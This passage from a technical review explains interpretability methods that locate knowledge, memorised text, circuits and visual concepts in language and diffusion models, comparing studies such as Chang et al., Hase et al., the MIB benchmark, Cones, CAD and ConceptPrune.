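Some of the "wrong" guesses may not be mistakes. Only the planted weights changed, but the frozen neurons still help to produce the sentence, for instance by handling its grammar, and a method gets no credit for selecting them. Also, nothing in ordinary training confines a sentence to a random 0.1% of the neurons. All the methods had higher recall at this setting than when the sentence was spread over 1% of the neurons, which Chang and colleagues suggest may be because the information was more concentrated. A memory that training had spread more widely could be harder to find than any of the planted ones.

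### Deleting texts that a model already knows

Chang and colleagues therefore ran a second test on texts that the models had memorised during their original training, such as poems, Bible verses and mailing addresses. Given the opening of such a text, the model continues it almost word for word. The researchers searched for the neurons behind one text, silenced them, and measured how many of its remaining tokens the model still predicted correctly. They repeated the measurement on the other memorised texts to check whether the effect was specific to the target text.

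The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when 0.5% of the neurons were silenced. Zero-Out has no result for the larger model.

| Method | GPT2-XL, target text | GPT2-XL, other texts | Pythia-6.9B, target text | Pythia-6.9B, other texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 | 4.8 | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 57.8 | 6.4 | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Zero-Out | 46.1 | 4.8 | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 | 3.4 | 32.3 | 4.9 |
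| Activations | 29.5 | 4.7 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random neurons | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The selected neurons matter to the target text, since removing random ones has almost no effect. But removing the selected neurons leaves much of the text intact and also damages other memorised texts. In GPT2-XL, accuracy fell about 12 times as much on the target text as on the other texts when Hard Concrete chose the neurons, but in the larger Pythia model it fell only about four times as much.

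The size of the cut explains part of the damage. When the researchers silenced only the top 0.1% of Pythia-6.9B's neurons, Hard Concrete lowered accuracy by 29.2 points on the target and 3.8 on the others. Going from 0.1% to 0.5% thus doubled the effect on the target and almost quadrupled the harm elsewhere. It also makes the comparison with integrated gradients less clear than it looks in the table. Integrated gradients seem much gentler, but they needed five times as many neurons to erase about as much as Hard Concrete did with 0.1%, and they did slightly more harm in the process. (In Pythia-2.8B, the same comparison favours integrated gradients.)

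Zero-Out's middling results are more surprising, because it measures exactly the effect of silencing a single neuron. But the effects of silencing neurons one at a time don't reliably predict the effect of silencing hundreds together. The degenerate pairs that Chen and colleagues found in BERT are an extreme case, since neither neuron in a pair looks important until both are removed. Chang and colleagues think the pruning methods do better because they consider many neurons at once.

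Erasing one mailing address often impaired the model's memory of other addresses, and there was similar confusion among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Hard Concrete may fail to separate the neurons for related texts, or the model may use the same neurons for several of them. If the neurons are shared, no method could delete one text cleanly by silencing neurons. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because nobody knows where these memories are actually stored. Chang and colleagues' first test doesn't help either, because it had no unrelated planted text to check.

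They also compared silencing about 300 neurons spread over the layers of GPT2-XL with silencing about 300 in a single layer, choosing the neurons by their integrated gradients scores. Silencing the spread-out neurons erased more of the target text than silencing neurons in any single layer except the first, where it also badly damaged the other texts. They conclude that the memory is distributed over many layers. This is probably true, but silencing a single layer was always likely to be less efficient, because taking 300 neurons from one layer means going much further down the ranking than taking six or seven from each.

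There are other practical methods for removing memorised text. *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* compares earlier strategies, including that of Chang and colleagues, on memorised noise and backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour). It reports that most trade speed against effectiveness.

### Causal tracing and the choice of a layer to edit

Editing a fact seems to be another way to test localisation. If a method has found where a model stores a fact, that should be the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They examined causal tracing, a method that Kevin Meng and colleagues used in 2022 to decide which layers to edit.

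Causal tracing needs three runs of the model. In the first, the prompt is "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. In the second, random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle" lowers the probability to 0.001. The third run uses the noisy prompt again, but at one token and one layer the researcher overwrites the feed-forward output with its value from the clean run. In practice they overwrite several neighbouring layers at once, five in most of Hase's experiments. Then:

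tracing effect = P(correct answer, noisy prompt with restored output) − P(correct answer, noisy prompt)

If restoring the layers around layer 6 brought the probability of "Seattle" back to 0.4, the effect would be 0.399, or about 43% of the probability the noise had removed. The method restores the outputs of whole feed-forward layers, so it does not measure the effects of individual neurons.

The effect is largest in the early to middle layers when averaged over many facts. Meng and colleagues therefore set their editing method, ROME, to change layer 6 of the 28 layers in GPT-J. ROME alters the second matrix of a single feed-forward layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. But Hase and colleagues found many individual facts that causal tracing places in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If ROME works by replacing what a layer stores, it should have trouble editing those facts at layer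 6.

To find out, they took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and edited each one at nine different layers. They measured success by the rewrite score:

rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

where P is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7/0.8, or 0.875, and a perfect edit scores 1. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse where the tracing effect was strong. At most other layers it was close to zero.

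The choice of which layer to edit alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These two percentages are weaker evidence against causal tracing than they seem, because ROME scored well at almost every layer. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer but the last, so almost all the variation was between the last layer and the rest, and hardly any was left for the tracing effect to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other kinds of edit. One kind erased the fact by making the right answer less likely, and another reinforced it. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more to explain, yet the tracing effect still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when they edited the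 model to give the right answer to a noisy prompt, which is nearly the situation that causal tracing itself sets up. Other measures of success, another set of facts and a second model, GPT2-XL, led to the same conclusion.

### Is the localisation wrong, or can edits work elsewhere?

One reading is that causal tracing finds the wrong place. If layer 18 stored a fact, erasing the fact should work best there, and it doesn't. Someone editing a model would do better to ignore the tracing results and always choose an early-to-middle layer, as Hase and colleagues advise.

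The other reading is that the tracing is right but an edit doesn't need to touch the stored fact. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total that passes through the whole network. Suppose layer 18 adds 3 to the score for "Spain", and an edit to layer 6 makes that layer add 8 to the score for "Sweden". The model now answers "Sweden", even though layer 18 still adds 3 to "Spain". An edit can also "erase" Spain by subtracting 3 at some other layer. Hase and colleagues describe this possibility as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They add that this would be surprising, because later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones, and swapping layers ruins a transformer.

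The second reading fits the evidence better. ROME succeeds at nearly every layer, and the fact can hardly be stored in full at all of them. So a successful edit at one layer is poor evidence that the fact is stored there, and equally poor evidence that it isn't stored elsewhere. Hase and colleagues similarly say that causal tracing shows where the model carries factual information during a run, not where best to intervene. They add that editing the selected units to support a localisation claim, as Dai and colleagues did, may provide no further evidence for it.

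This criticism applies less strongly to ablation. An editing method looks for any change that produces the desired answer, so it can write something new into a layer that had nothing to do with the fact. Setting a neuron to zero only removes its contribution. If the model then becomes less likely to state the fact, the neuron was contributing in some way, even if only by helping with grammar.

Causal tracing did help in choosing which token to target. It indicated that feed-forward layers matter most at the last token of the subject, and ROME does work better on average when it targets that token. Hase and colleagues caution that nobody had checked this for individual facts, the level at which tracing failed to predict which layer to edit. Their own experiments covered short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

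### A benchmark with a built-in circuit

Researchers had long tested each new localisation method on their own choice of tasks and measures. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides a common set of both. Part of it covers circuits, which are sets of a model's modules and the connections between them that together perform a task. A method gives each unit, usually a connection, an attribution score.

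In one of the tasks, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". To test a circuit, Mueller and colleagues leave it alone and give every other connection the value it would have had on an altered prompt with a different answer. They then measure the margin m by which the model prefers the right answer to the altered one, and calculate

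faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_full − m_empty)

where m_full is the margin of the intact model and m_empty is the margin with every connection replaced. If these are 4 and −4 and the circuit reaches 2, its faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75. Since a method can produce circuits of any size, they repeat this for ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and average the distance between faithfulness and 1. A distance of zero means that even the smallest circuits behave like the full model.

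This test still measures only effects, so Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to perform the same task through a circuit they had designed. With that model, they could measure how often a method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it. Random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect method scores 1.

| Method | Distance, GPT-2 (lower is better) | Distance, Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) | Recovery of the known circuit (higher is better) |
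|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact effect of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching, integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching, integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

To estimate the effect of replacing a connection's value, attribution patching multiplies a gradient by the size of the change. The two variants below it average the gradient over several intermediate points. The information flow routes method searches, without any intervention, for pairs of modules where the output of one closely resembles the input of the other.

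The results in the last column don't follow the same pattern as those in the other two. Information flow routes barely beat random scores in Qwen-2.5, but they recover the known circuit as well as integrated gradients over inputs, the method that Mueller and colleagues rate best overall. Measuring the exact effect of each connection works very well in GPT-2 but does worse than guessing on the known circuit. The researchers suggest this is because the method is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because it tests connections one at a time, which is also Zero-Out's weakness.

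By contrast, Chang and colleagues had found that their planted memories and their deletion test ranked the five methods in the same order. The known circuit is weaker evidence because it comes from one small model and because even random scores were some way from 0.5. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to assume that the method whose circuits best imitate a model has also found the connections the model really uses.

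### Neurons compared with sparse autoencoder features

The other part of the benchmark tests whether researchers can find a single variable inside a model, such as the continent a city is in. They run the model on a question about Paris, replace the selected units' values with those from a run about Tokyo, and let the model finish. If the units carry the continent and nothing else, the model should place Paris in Asia but still say that people there speak French. Half of the questions concern the variable under test and half concern a different one, so units score well only if replacing their values changes the first variable and leaves the other unchanged.

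Mueller and colleagues compared several kinds of unit on this test. They call any entry of any hidden vector a "neuron", including entries in the running total between layers. This is broader than a feed-forward neuron. For both neurons and sparse autoencoder features, they trained a mask to select the units that scored best. Another method, distributed alignment search, learns new directions for the variable in question. The table shows the percentage of correct outcomes in Gemma-2, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

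| Units | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned for the variable | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 62 (70) |
| Neurons | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 54 (58) |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 53 (59) |
| The whole vector | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) |

Autoencoder features were no better than neurons here, and on some other tasks they were clearly worse. In multiple-choice questions, for instance, where the variable was the position of the right answer, neurons averaged 63% in Gemma-2 and the features averaged 51%.

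This counts against the hope that a sparse autoencoder will automatically separate concepts that neurons mix. Directions learned for the variable usually did better than both neurons and autoencoder features, so the result doesn't show that neurons are the right units. But those directions had an advantage, because they were trained using the variable itself, while the autoencoders had already been trained for general use. No method did well at finding the "carry the one" step in two-digit addition, perhaps because the models don't add that way.

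*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition on the same benchmark, in which entrants improved the circuits by combining several methods and filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. Methods that learned non-linear combinations of neurons, which can follow curves as well as straight directions, did much better at finding variables.

### How much the selection changes with the data

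The success of that filter suggests that instability was a real problem for these methods. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured it in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, starting with GPT-2 small, where they could compute the exact effect of every connection on every prompt. For a typical connection, the standard deviation of the effect across prompts was about half the mean. When they approximated the effects with attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. So some of the variation comes from the approximation, but a good deal of it comes from the model itself, because a connection matters more for some prompts than for others.

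If prompts are independent, the uncertainty of an average over them shrinks with the square root of their number. With a standard deviation of half the mean, averaging over 100 prompts leaves an error of about 5% of the mean. But a circuit includes only connections whose averages pass a cut-off, and connections near the cut-off can move in or out when the data change slightly.

To see how often this happens, Méloux and colleagues repeated the whole search on altered data. They used attribution patching with integrated gradients on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Overlap is again the number of shared units, here connections, divided by the number that appear in at least one selection. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

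| Change to the data | Mean overlap | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts 100 times, with repeats | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

If two circuits have 20 connections each, an overlap of 0.561 means they share about 14, and 0.79 means they share about 18. The researchers tentatively propose a minimum overlap of 0.8 under resampling for calling a circuit stable, and the average here is far below that. Overlap was also lower and more variable in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small.

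Resampling old prompts did more harm than bringing in new ones, which seems odd. This is perhaps because a resampled set repeats some prompts and omits others, so it has fewer distinct examples. The figure for paraphrases isn't quite comparable with the others, because the researchers didn't paraphrase the prompts for one of their three tasks. So it is too early to say that circuits are robust to rewording.

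Even so, 0.8 is much higher than any score Chen and colleagues found for knowledge neurons, where the average for consistent facts was about 0.2 on a more lenient measure. The two studies used different units, but the gap is probably mainly because Chen and colleagues searched separately for each wording of a fact, while a circuit comes from an average over a whole set of prompts. Averaging makes the selection more repeatable even if the model uses different units for individual prompts.

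The settings of the method can matter more than the data. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the task was to complete a range of years with a later year. Two combinations of settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections, with errors of 0.19 and 0.20. The circuits shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086. The difference in size accounts for some of this, since the overlap couldn't have exceeded 0.36, but two nearly separate sets of connections still reproduced the model about equally well. The low overlaps on the task with Mary and John mean less, because the same model's circuits didn't work there, and their answers differed from the model's on at least 69% of prompts.

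When the researchers corrupted prompts by adding noise to the token vectors, as causal tracing does, the circuits they found in GPT-2 small also changed with the amount of noise. A study that uses a single noise level might therefore have identified different units at another level.

### When several answers are equally correct

More data could reduce this kind of instability, but it won't help if the network contains several equally good answers. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when even unlimited data cannot determine it uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in networks small enough to search completely.

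One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tested every possible sub-network by deleting everything outside it, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then started with two candidate procedures for computing XOR and looked for neurons that behave like the steps of each. Both fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways in total. So even someone who knows everything about this network and can run every test on it can't say which neurons carry out which step.

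The number 85 slightly overstates the problem, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by one harmless connection. Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. They also argue that one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. In a bigger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. But when the researchers trained a network to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. A language model does many things with the same weights, so it may have fewer alternative explanations than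 these toy networks. Nobody can check this by enumeration, because a language model has far too many possible sub-networks.

The unstable circuits in GPT-2 and Llama are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it, since noise and a few borderline connections could produce the same pattern. Planting a memory avoids only part of the problem. The researchers know which weights they changed, so they can check whether a method finds them, but removing any of several different sets of neurons may still make the model forget the sentence.

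## Cones and component attribution: scoring diffusion weights by their effect on an objective

When a language model answers a factual question, researchers can measure how much each unit changes the probability of the answer. A picture has no such answer, so to use gradients in a diffusion model, researchers must first choose an objective, a number that tracks how well the model draws the concept. They can then score every weight by how much the objective would change without it.

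Cones and Component Attribution for Diffusion Models (CAD) both score a diffusion model's weights by their effect on an objective, using nearly the same formula. Deleting the weights that Cones selects makes a concept appear. CAD has one version that erases a concept and another that strengthens it.

### A loss for one particular cat

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Cones*, worked on customised generation, in which a user has three to five photographs of, say, their own cat and wants the model to draw that cat in new scenes. Earlier methods such as DreamBooth retrain the model so that a rare token, written V*, becomes the cat's name. Liu and colleagues took over DreamBooth's training objective, which they call the concept-implanting loss:

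L_con = L_sub + λ · L_pr

L_sub is the squared error the model makes when it restores a noised photograph of the cat using the prompt "A V* cat". L_pr is the same error for pictures of other cats with their own prompts. It discourages the model from drawing the user's cat when someone asks for any cat, and λ sets how much this term counts.

The "concept neurons" in Cones are individual weights in the attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Liu and colleagues searched only the key and value matrices, because earlier work by Kumari and colleagues had suggested that these have the most influence on how a subject is generated. The narrower search takes less compute, but it can't show whether the feed-forward layers matter more.

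Not all of these matrices are in cross-attention layers, whose keys and values stay constant across denoising steps. Liu and colleagues display the mask for only one layer, and its name suggests that it is a self-attention layer, where image positions attend to one another. Its keys and values are computed from the partly denoised image, so they change from step to step.

### From gradients to a mask

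Let θ be one weight and g the gradient of the loss with respect to it. Liu and colleagues prove that shrinking θ slightly towards zero lowers the loss exactly when

θ · g > 0

If θ is 2 and g is 0.5, reducing the weight to 1.9 lowers the loss by about 0.05. The same happens if θ is −2 and g is −0.5, because shrinking the weight toward zero then raises it to −1.9. If the signs differ, shrinking the weight raises the loss.

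The theorem makes every weight with a positive product a concept neuron. That would be far too many, since hardly any gradient is exactly zero and every weight falls on one side or the other. The algorithm therefore repeats the measurement K times and changes all the weights a little after each round:

θ ← θ · (1 − ρ · θ · g)

Here ρ is a small constant. Weights with a positive product shrink and those with a negative product grow. The algorithm adds up each weight's products over the K rounds and includes the weight in the mask if the sum exceeds a threshold τ.

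Adding up the products favours weights whose gradients keep the same sign. With a threshold of 1, a weight that scores 0.3 in each of four rounds passes with 1.2, while one that alternates between 1 and −1 ends at zero and fails. But a weight that scores 5 in one round and zero in the other three also passes, because the threshold applies to the total and not to the number of rounds with a positive sign.

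Liu and colleagues give every weight a multiplier that starts at 1, train the multipliers to lower the loss, and select the weights whose multipliers have fallen furthest. This resembles the pruning methods that Chang and colleagues tested. Unlike Hard Concrete, however, Cones does not penalise the size of the mask, so the threshold alone determines how many weights it selects.

### One mask for all photographs and denoising steps

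The concept-implanting loss is an average over photographs, random noise and denoising steps, and each round estimates it from a small random sample. For a single subject, Liu and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds with two examples each, so the final sums combine about 2,000 draws and produce one mask for the whole denoising process.

This averaging can hide weights that matter at particular time steps. If deleting a weight would lower the loss by 1 in the noisy half of the process and raise it by 1 in the other half, its scores cancel and it stays out of the mask, although it affects every step. A weight that matters for only one of the photographs can also be left out, or it can be included if its effect there is large enough.

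Liu and colleagues did not measure how stable the selection was. They did not repeat the search with other photographs of the same cat or other random seeds, or compare masks from early and late steps.

### Deleting weights to make something appear

When Liu and colleagues set the selected weights to zero, with no further training, the model drew the subject, and the subject's outline appeared in the attention map for the token V*. When they instead trained those weights to new values, at several levels of numerical precision, the pictures looked about as good. The choice of weights seems to matter more than the exact values they are given.

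This reverses the usual ablation test, in which deleting the weights should make the concept disappear. The model had never learned this cat as V*, so the selected weights can't have been storing it. The information about the cat comes from the photographs and is encoded in the choice of which weights to delete. The list for one subject takes up 1.43 MB, or around 360,000 weights at four bytes per entry, which is ample room to describe a cat. Cones is therefore better understood as a way of training by deletion than as evidence that a model stores each subject in a separate set of weights.

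Cones works well as a training method. Liu and colleagues scored the generated images with CLIP, a network that measures how closely an image matches a text or another image. With one subject, images from Cones matched the prompt slightly better than those from DreamBooth (0.361 against 0.344) and resembled the subject slightly less (0.725 against 0.731). With four subjects in one image, Cones scored higher on both prompt match (0.285 against 0.238) and resemblance (0.653 against 0.597).

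To combine subjects, Liu and colleagues joined their masks. Deleting the weights for a cat together with those for a wooden pot gave pictures of both. They then usually refined the joined mask by running the search again within it. The masks covered 1.32% of the attention weights with one subject, 2.43% with two, 4.54% with three and 7.01% with four.

Liu and colleagues show one layer in which the cat and the pot share only 2.42% of their selected weights, and they take this as a sign that the subjects are well separated. Two random sets that each cover 1.32% of the weights would share about 0.7%, so if this layer is typical, the overlap, though small, is over three times what chance would give.

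Cones also searched for both subjects at once, using the sum of the two losses. The resulting set shared 53.27% of its weights with the set formed by joining the two separate selections. Depending on how the overlap is counted, 30% to 47% of the selection changed even though the subjects were the same. This is the closest the paper comes to testing stability, and it suggests that many different selections can produce the same cat and pot.

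### Estimating the effect of removing each weight

Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, started from weights that a model already uses for a concept. They wanted to give each weight a score, so that adding up scores would predict the objective J after any set of weights was removed. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, had obtained such scores for image classifiers and language models by ablating random groups of components and fitting a linear regression. This took up to 200,000 ablated runs, far too many for a diffusion model, where each picture takes dozens of passes.

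CAD replaces the regression with a first-order Taylor estimate, which treats the objective as a straight line near the model's present weights:

score of weight i = wᵢ · ∂J/∂wᵢ

This needs only one forward and one backward pass for all the weights together. The theorem behind Cones uses the same product with a different objective.

For erasing a concept, J is the squared difference between two noise estimates for the same noisy picture, one made with the concept as the prompt and one with an empty prompt. If removing a weight brings the two estimates closer together, the prompt has lost some of its influence. The empty prompt serves as a contrast prompt, but a crude one, because a weight that helps draw any object the user names can score high for "parachute" without being specific to parachutes.

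To strengthen a concept, Nguyen and colleagues used a few real images of it and set J to the negative of the model's error in predicting the noise. A weight with a negative score makes the model worse at drawing the concept, so removing it should help. Cones uses the same rule apart from the minus sign. Nguyen and colleagues' negative components are what Liu and colleagues call concept neurons.

Nguyen and colleagues describe their study as the first to show that negative components exist, and they distinguish it from Cones because Cones inserts new subjects. The purposes do differ, but mathematically, Cones had already selected weights because they hindered generation of the desired picture.

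### Promoters and suppressors

A weight can be highly active when a concept is present either because it promotes the concept or because it suppresses it. Suppose two weights both equal 2, and each receives an input of 1 and feeds its own neuron, so both neurons have an activation of 2. One neuron adds its activation to a score for "parachute", and the other subtracts it. The rest of the network contributes 3, so the score is 3 + 2 − 2 = 3.

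| Weight | Size of weight × size of input | Weight × gradient | Score for "parachute" after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoter | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Suppressor | 2 | −2 | 5 |

A method that uses only large activations, or weight times activation as ConceptPrune does, cannot distinguish these two weights, because they are the same size and respond equally to the concept. Their effects differ later in the network, and the gradient captures this because it accounts for the whole path from each weight to the objective. Taking the absolute value of the gradient score would discard this difference.

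Removing one weight lowers the score from 3 to 1, and removing the other raises it to 5. Removing both leaves it at 3, so a researcher who tests them only together might conclude that neither is related to parachutes. A mask that mixes promoters with suppressors can therefore fail the removal test even if every weight in it matters to the concept. Contrast prompts don't solve this, because both weights respond more strongly when the prompt mentions a parachute.

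### Erasing objects, nudity and styles

Nguyen and colleagues hypothesised that a small number of weights represents a concept, and that removing them stops the model from generating that concept without affecting others. They neither claimed nor tested that the same weights would be found again.

They erased ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, and checked 500 pictures per class with a standard image classifier. In each row of every feed-forward weight matrix, they removed at most the top 0.1% of the weights, or five in a row of 5,000. This cap spreads the removed weights over the whole network, so the method can suggest that an object depends on few weights but would not reveal if those weights were all in one place.

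They repeated the test on other kinds of layer. The table shows the average percentage of pictures that the classifier recognised as the intended object:

| Where they removed weights | Erased object | Other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| Feed-forward layers | 1.8 | 71.2 |
| Self-attention | 5.3 | 58.0 |
| Cross-attention | 25.4 | 42.3 |
| Residual connections | 19.0 | 20.9 |

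Removing the selected weights in the feed-forward layers almost eliminated the target and lowered the scores for the other objects by seven percentage points on average. In the worst case, erasing garbage trucks lowered the score for the others from 77.4% to 63.7%. The effect is fairly specific but not limited to the target, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the removed weights probably serve several concepts.

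Cross-attention did much worse, even though the prompt's words influence the image there. Yet UCE, which rewrites cross-attention weights so that one concept's name produces another concept, reduced the erased objects to about 3% with no average loss on the others. An edit can work well where the score identifies no separable store of the concept, as Hase and colleagues found with facts.

To erase nudity, Nguyen and colleagues removed 0.075% of the weights. On 4,702 prompts that tend to produce unsafe images, an automatic detector's count of exposed body parts fell from 798 to 43. The CLIP score for ordinary prompts barely changed, from 31.32 to 31.30. The results were less clear for other versions of Stable Diffusion. In version 2.1, 277 of 761 detections remained, and when they tried to erase churches, the classifier still recognised a church in 38% of the pictures.

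An attacker with full access to a pruned model's weights can search for prompts that bring the erased concept back. Two such attacks recovered nudity in 68% and 69% of attempts, and parachutes in 46% and 56%. Tench, a kind of fish, returned in only about a fifth of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues take these results as evidence for localisation, because CAD resisted the attacks better than most rival methods. But a concept is still largely in the model if a different prompt recovers it in two out of three attempts. The deleted weights helped the model turn the usual words into the picture, but the model can still produce it in other ways.

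Artistic styles were harder to separate. Removing Rembrandt's style also changed pictures in Caravaggio's style, and vice versa, which fits the resemblance between the two painters' work.

### Strengthening a concept by deletion

To test the negative components, Nguyen and colleagues chose five photographs of each of five objects that the model often got wrong. After they deleted the weights with the most negative scores, the share of cassette players recognised rose from 7.2% to 27.6%, and the share of chain saws from 69.0% to 98.2%. The other three objects all ended above 93%. Recognition of objects outside these five fell by between 0.4 and 4 percentage points. For nudity, the detector's count rose from 798 to 991.

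Surprisingly, deleting parts of a network can improve it, but some of the gain may come from producing pictures that are easier for this particular classifier to recognise. Nguyen and colleagues used only photographs that their classifier recognised correctly, and they used the same classifier to judge the results. The search also lowers the error on those five photographs, so it is a mild form of training on them, as in Cones. A deleted weight may have been suppressing cassette players, or it may only have kept the model from drawing them in the style of these photographs.

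The effect also varied by concept. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the figure for parachutes rose from 63.2% to 96.4%, but the figure for cassette players rose only from 15.6% to 18.6%, and the nudity count rose only from 761 to 786.

### Scores at separate denoising steps

Like Cones, CAD averages its objective over the denoising steps, and Nguyen and colleagues left the attribution of particular stages to future work. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) computed separate gradient scores for steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28 in Stable Diffusion 3.5. They scored 1,375 components, mainly attention heads and feed-forward modules, rather than individual weights.

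For this they needed an objective they could evaluate partway through generation. They trained a language model to answer questions about the final picture, such as the colour of a door, from the diffusion model's activations. The objective was how strongly the language model favoured one answer ("red") over another ("blue"). They averaged the scores over 16 pairs of prompts for each attribute.

The feed-forward modules in the earliest blocks scored high at all three steps and for every attribute that Yamamoto and colleagues displayed. Other top components differed between attributes such as render style and wetness. Later in the process, the four highest-scoring components took a growing share of the total score, and the prompt's tokens contributed less through attention. So part of the selection is stable over time, but the most stable units seem to serve image generation in general. The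 changing shares are harder to interpret because Yamamoto and colleagues trained a separate reader for each step, and the readers may differ in what they detect.

To test the scores from step 6, the researchers swapped the outputs of the top-scoring components between two pictures that differed in one attribute, at every denoising step. Swapping four components changed the attribute in 56% of cases, and swapping 32 changed it in 86%. Swapping the same numbers of random components changed it in 7.5% and 12.5% of cases. Components selected at one early step can therefore control an attribute when they are swapped at every step, but the test doesn't show whether a search at step 21 would have found the same ones.

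### When many weights go at once

A first-order estimate is reliable for small changes, but setting a weight to zero can be a large change. The gradient may change as the weight moves toward zero, which is why Dai and colleagues used integrated gradients.

Removing many weights together causes a further problem. Write gᵢ for the gradient of J with respect to weight i, and Hᵢⱼ for how quickly that gradient changes when weight j changes. The fall in J is then

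Σᵢ wᵢgᵢ − ½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢwⱼHᵢⱼ + further terms

CAD keeps only the first sum. For 1,000 weights, that sum has 1,000 terms, while the second covers about half a million pairs. The second sum can therefore be large even if each pair interacts only a little.

If two weights of 2 and 3 lie one after the other on the same path, then J = 2 × 3 = 6. Each weight has a score of 6, because removing either one cuts the path. The estimate for removing both is 12, but J can only fall by 6. The estimate is too low when two weights can replace each other, like the degenerate pairs of neurons in BERT.

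Shah and colleagues measured how much this matters in an image classifier. They ablated random groups containing 5% of its 22,720 filters, which are small blocks of weights, and compared the predicted effects with the real ones. Their regression reached a correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.34 for the best simpler method, which used the exact effect of ablating each filter alone. Estimating that effect from weight times gradient did no better. So a more accurate score for single units would not have solved the problem. The regression also adds up one score per unit, but it learns those scores from runs in which many other units are ablated too.

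Nguyen and colleagues checked their estimates by removing small random sets of weights 1,000 times, and found a good correlation between the predicted and actual changes in the objective. But to erase a concept, they remove the highest-scoring weights. These are more likely than random ones to lie on the same paths, and their scores are more likely to be overestimates, since an overestimate helps a weight rank highly. This may not matter much for erasing, because the method needs only a roughly correct ranking, and the pictures show that it usually had one. It matters more if somebody interprets the size of a score as the weight's share of the concept.

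In another experiment, they enlarged suppressors instead of deleting promoters, and the response was uneven. Multiplying the suppressors by 1.5 left the target objects at 78.3%, practically unchanged. Multiplying them by 2 brought the targets down to 3.5% and the other objects to 70.6%, and multiplying them by 3 brought the others down to 35.8%. If the response were linear, multiplying by 1.5 would have had half the effect of multiplying by 2. A classifier's output can change abruptly even when the image changes smoothly, so the objective itself may have responded more linearly than these percentages suggest.

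Cones takes a larger step away from the point where it measures its gradients. The derivation of its faster algorithm assumes the weights stay close to their original values during the search, but the method then sets more than 1% of the attention weights to zero at once. The subjects do appear, so the selection is useful, but Liu and colleagues do not compare the predicted fall in the loss with the actual fall.

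## ConceptPrune: removing weights that respond in the first denoising steps

Unlike Cones and CAD, ConceptPrune needs no objective to optimise and no backward pass through the network. Chavhan and colleagues record activations while Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates images with and without a concept, then delete the weights that carry the strongest signals when the concept is present. They only delete weights from the second matrix of each of the model's 16 feed-forward layers. Researchers disagree about whether that is the right place to look.

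### Measuring the signal through a weight

The search starts with pairs of contrasting prompts, one with the concept and one without it. For Van Gogh there were 20 pairs, such as "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" and "a cat", and the other pairs replaced the cat with dogs, chairs, bottles and other everyday things. For parachutes, one prompt might be "a parachute in a garden" and the other "a garden".

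Both prompts in a pair start from the same noise, so any difference in activations at the first denoising step comes from the wording. By the tenth step the two unfinished images also differ, and a neuron may be more active for one prompt than for the other simply because the compositions are different.

For the attribution score, Chavhan and colleagues borrowed Wanda, which Mingjie Sun and colleagues designed for shrinking language models:

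score of weight (i, j) = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Hⱼ‖

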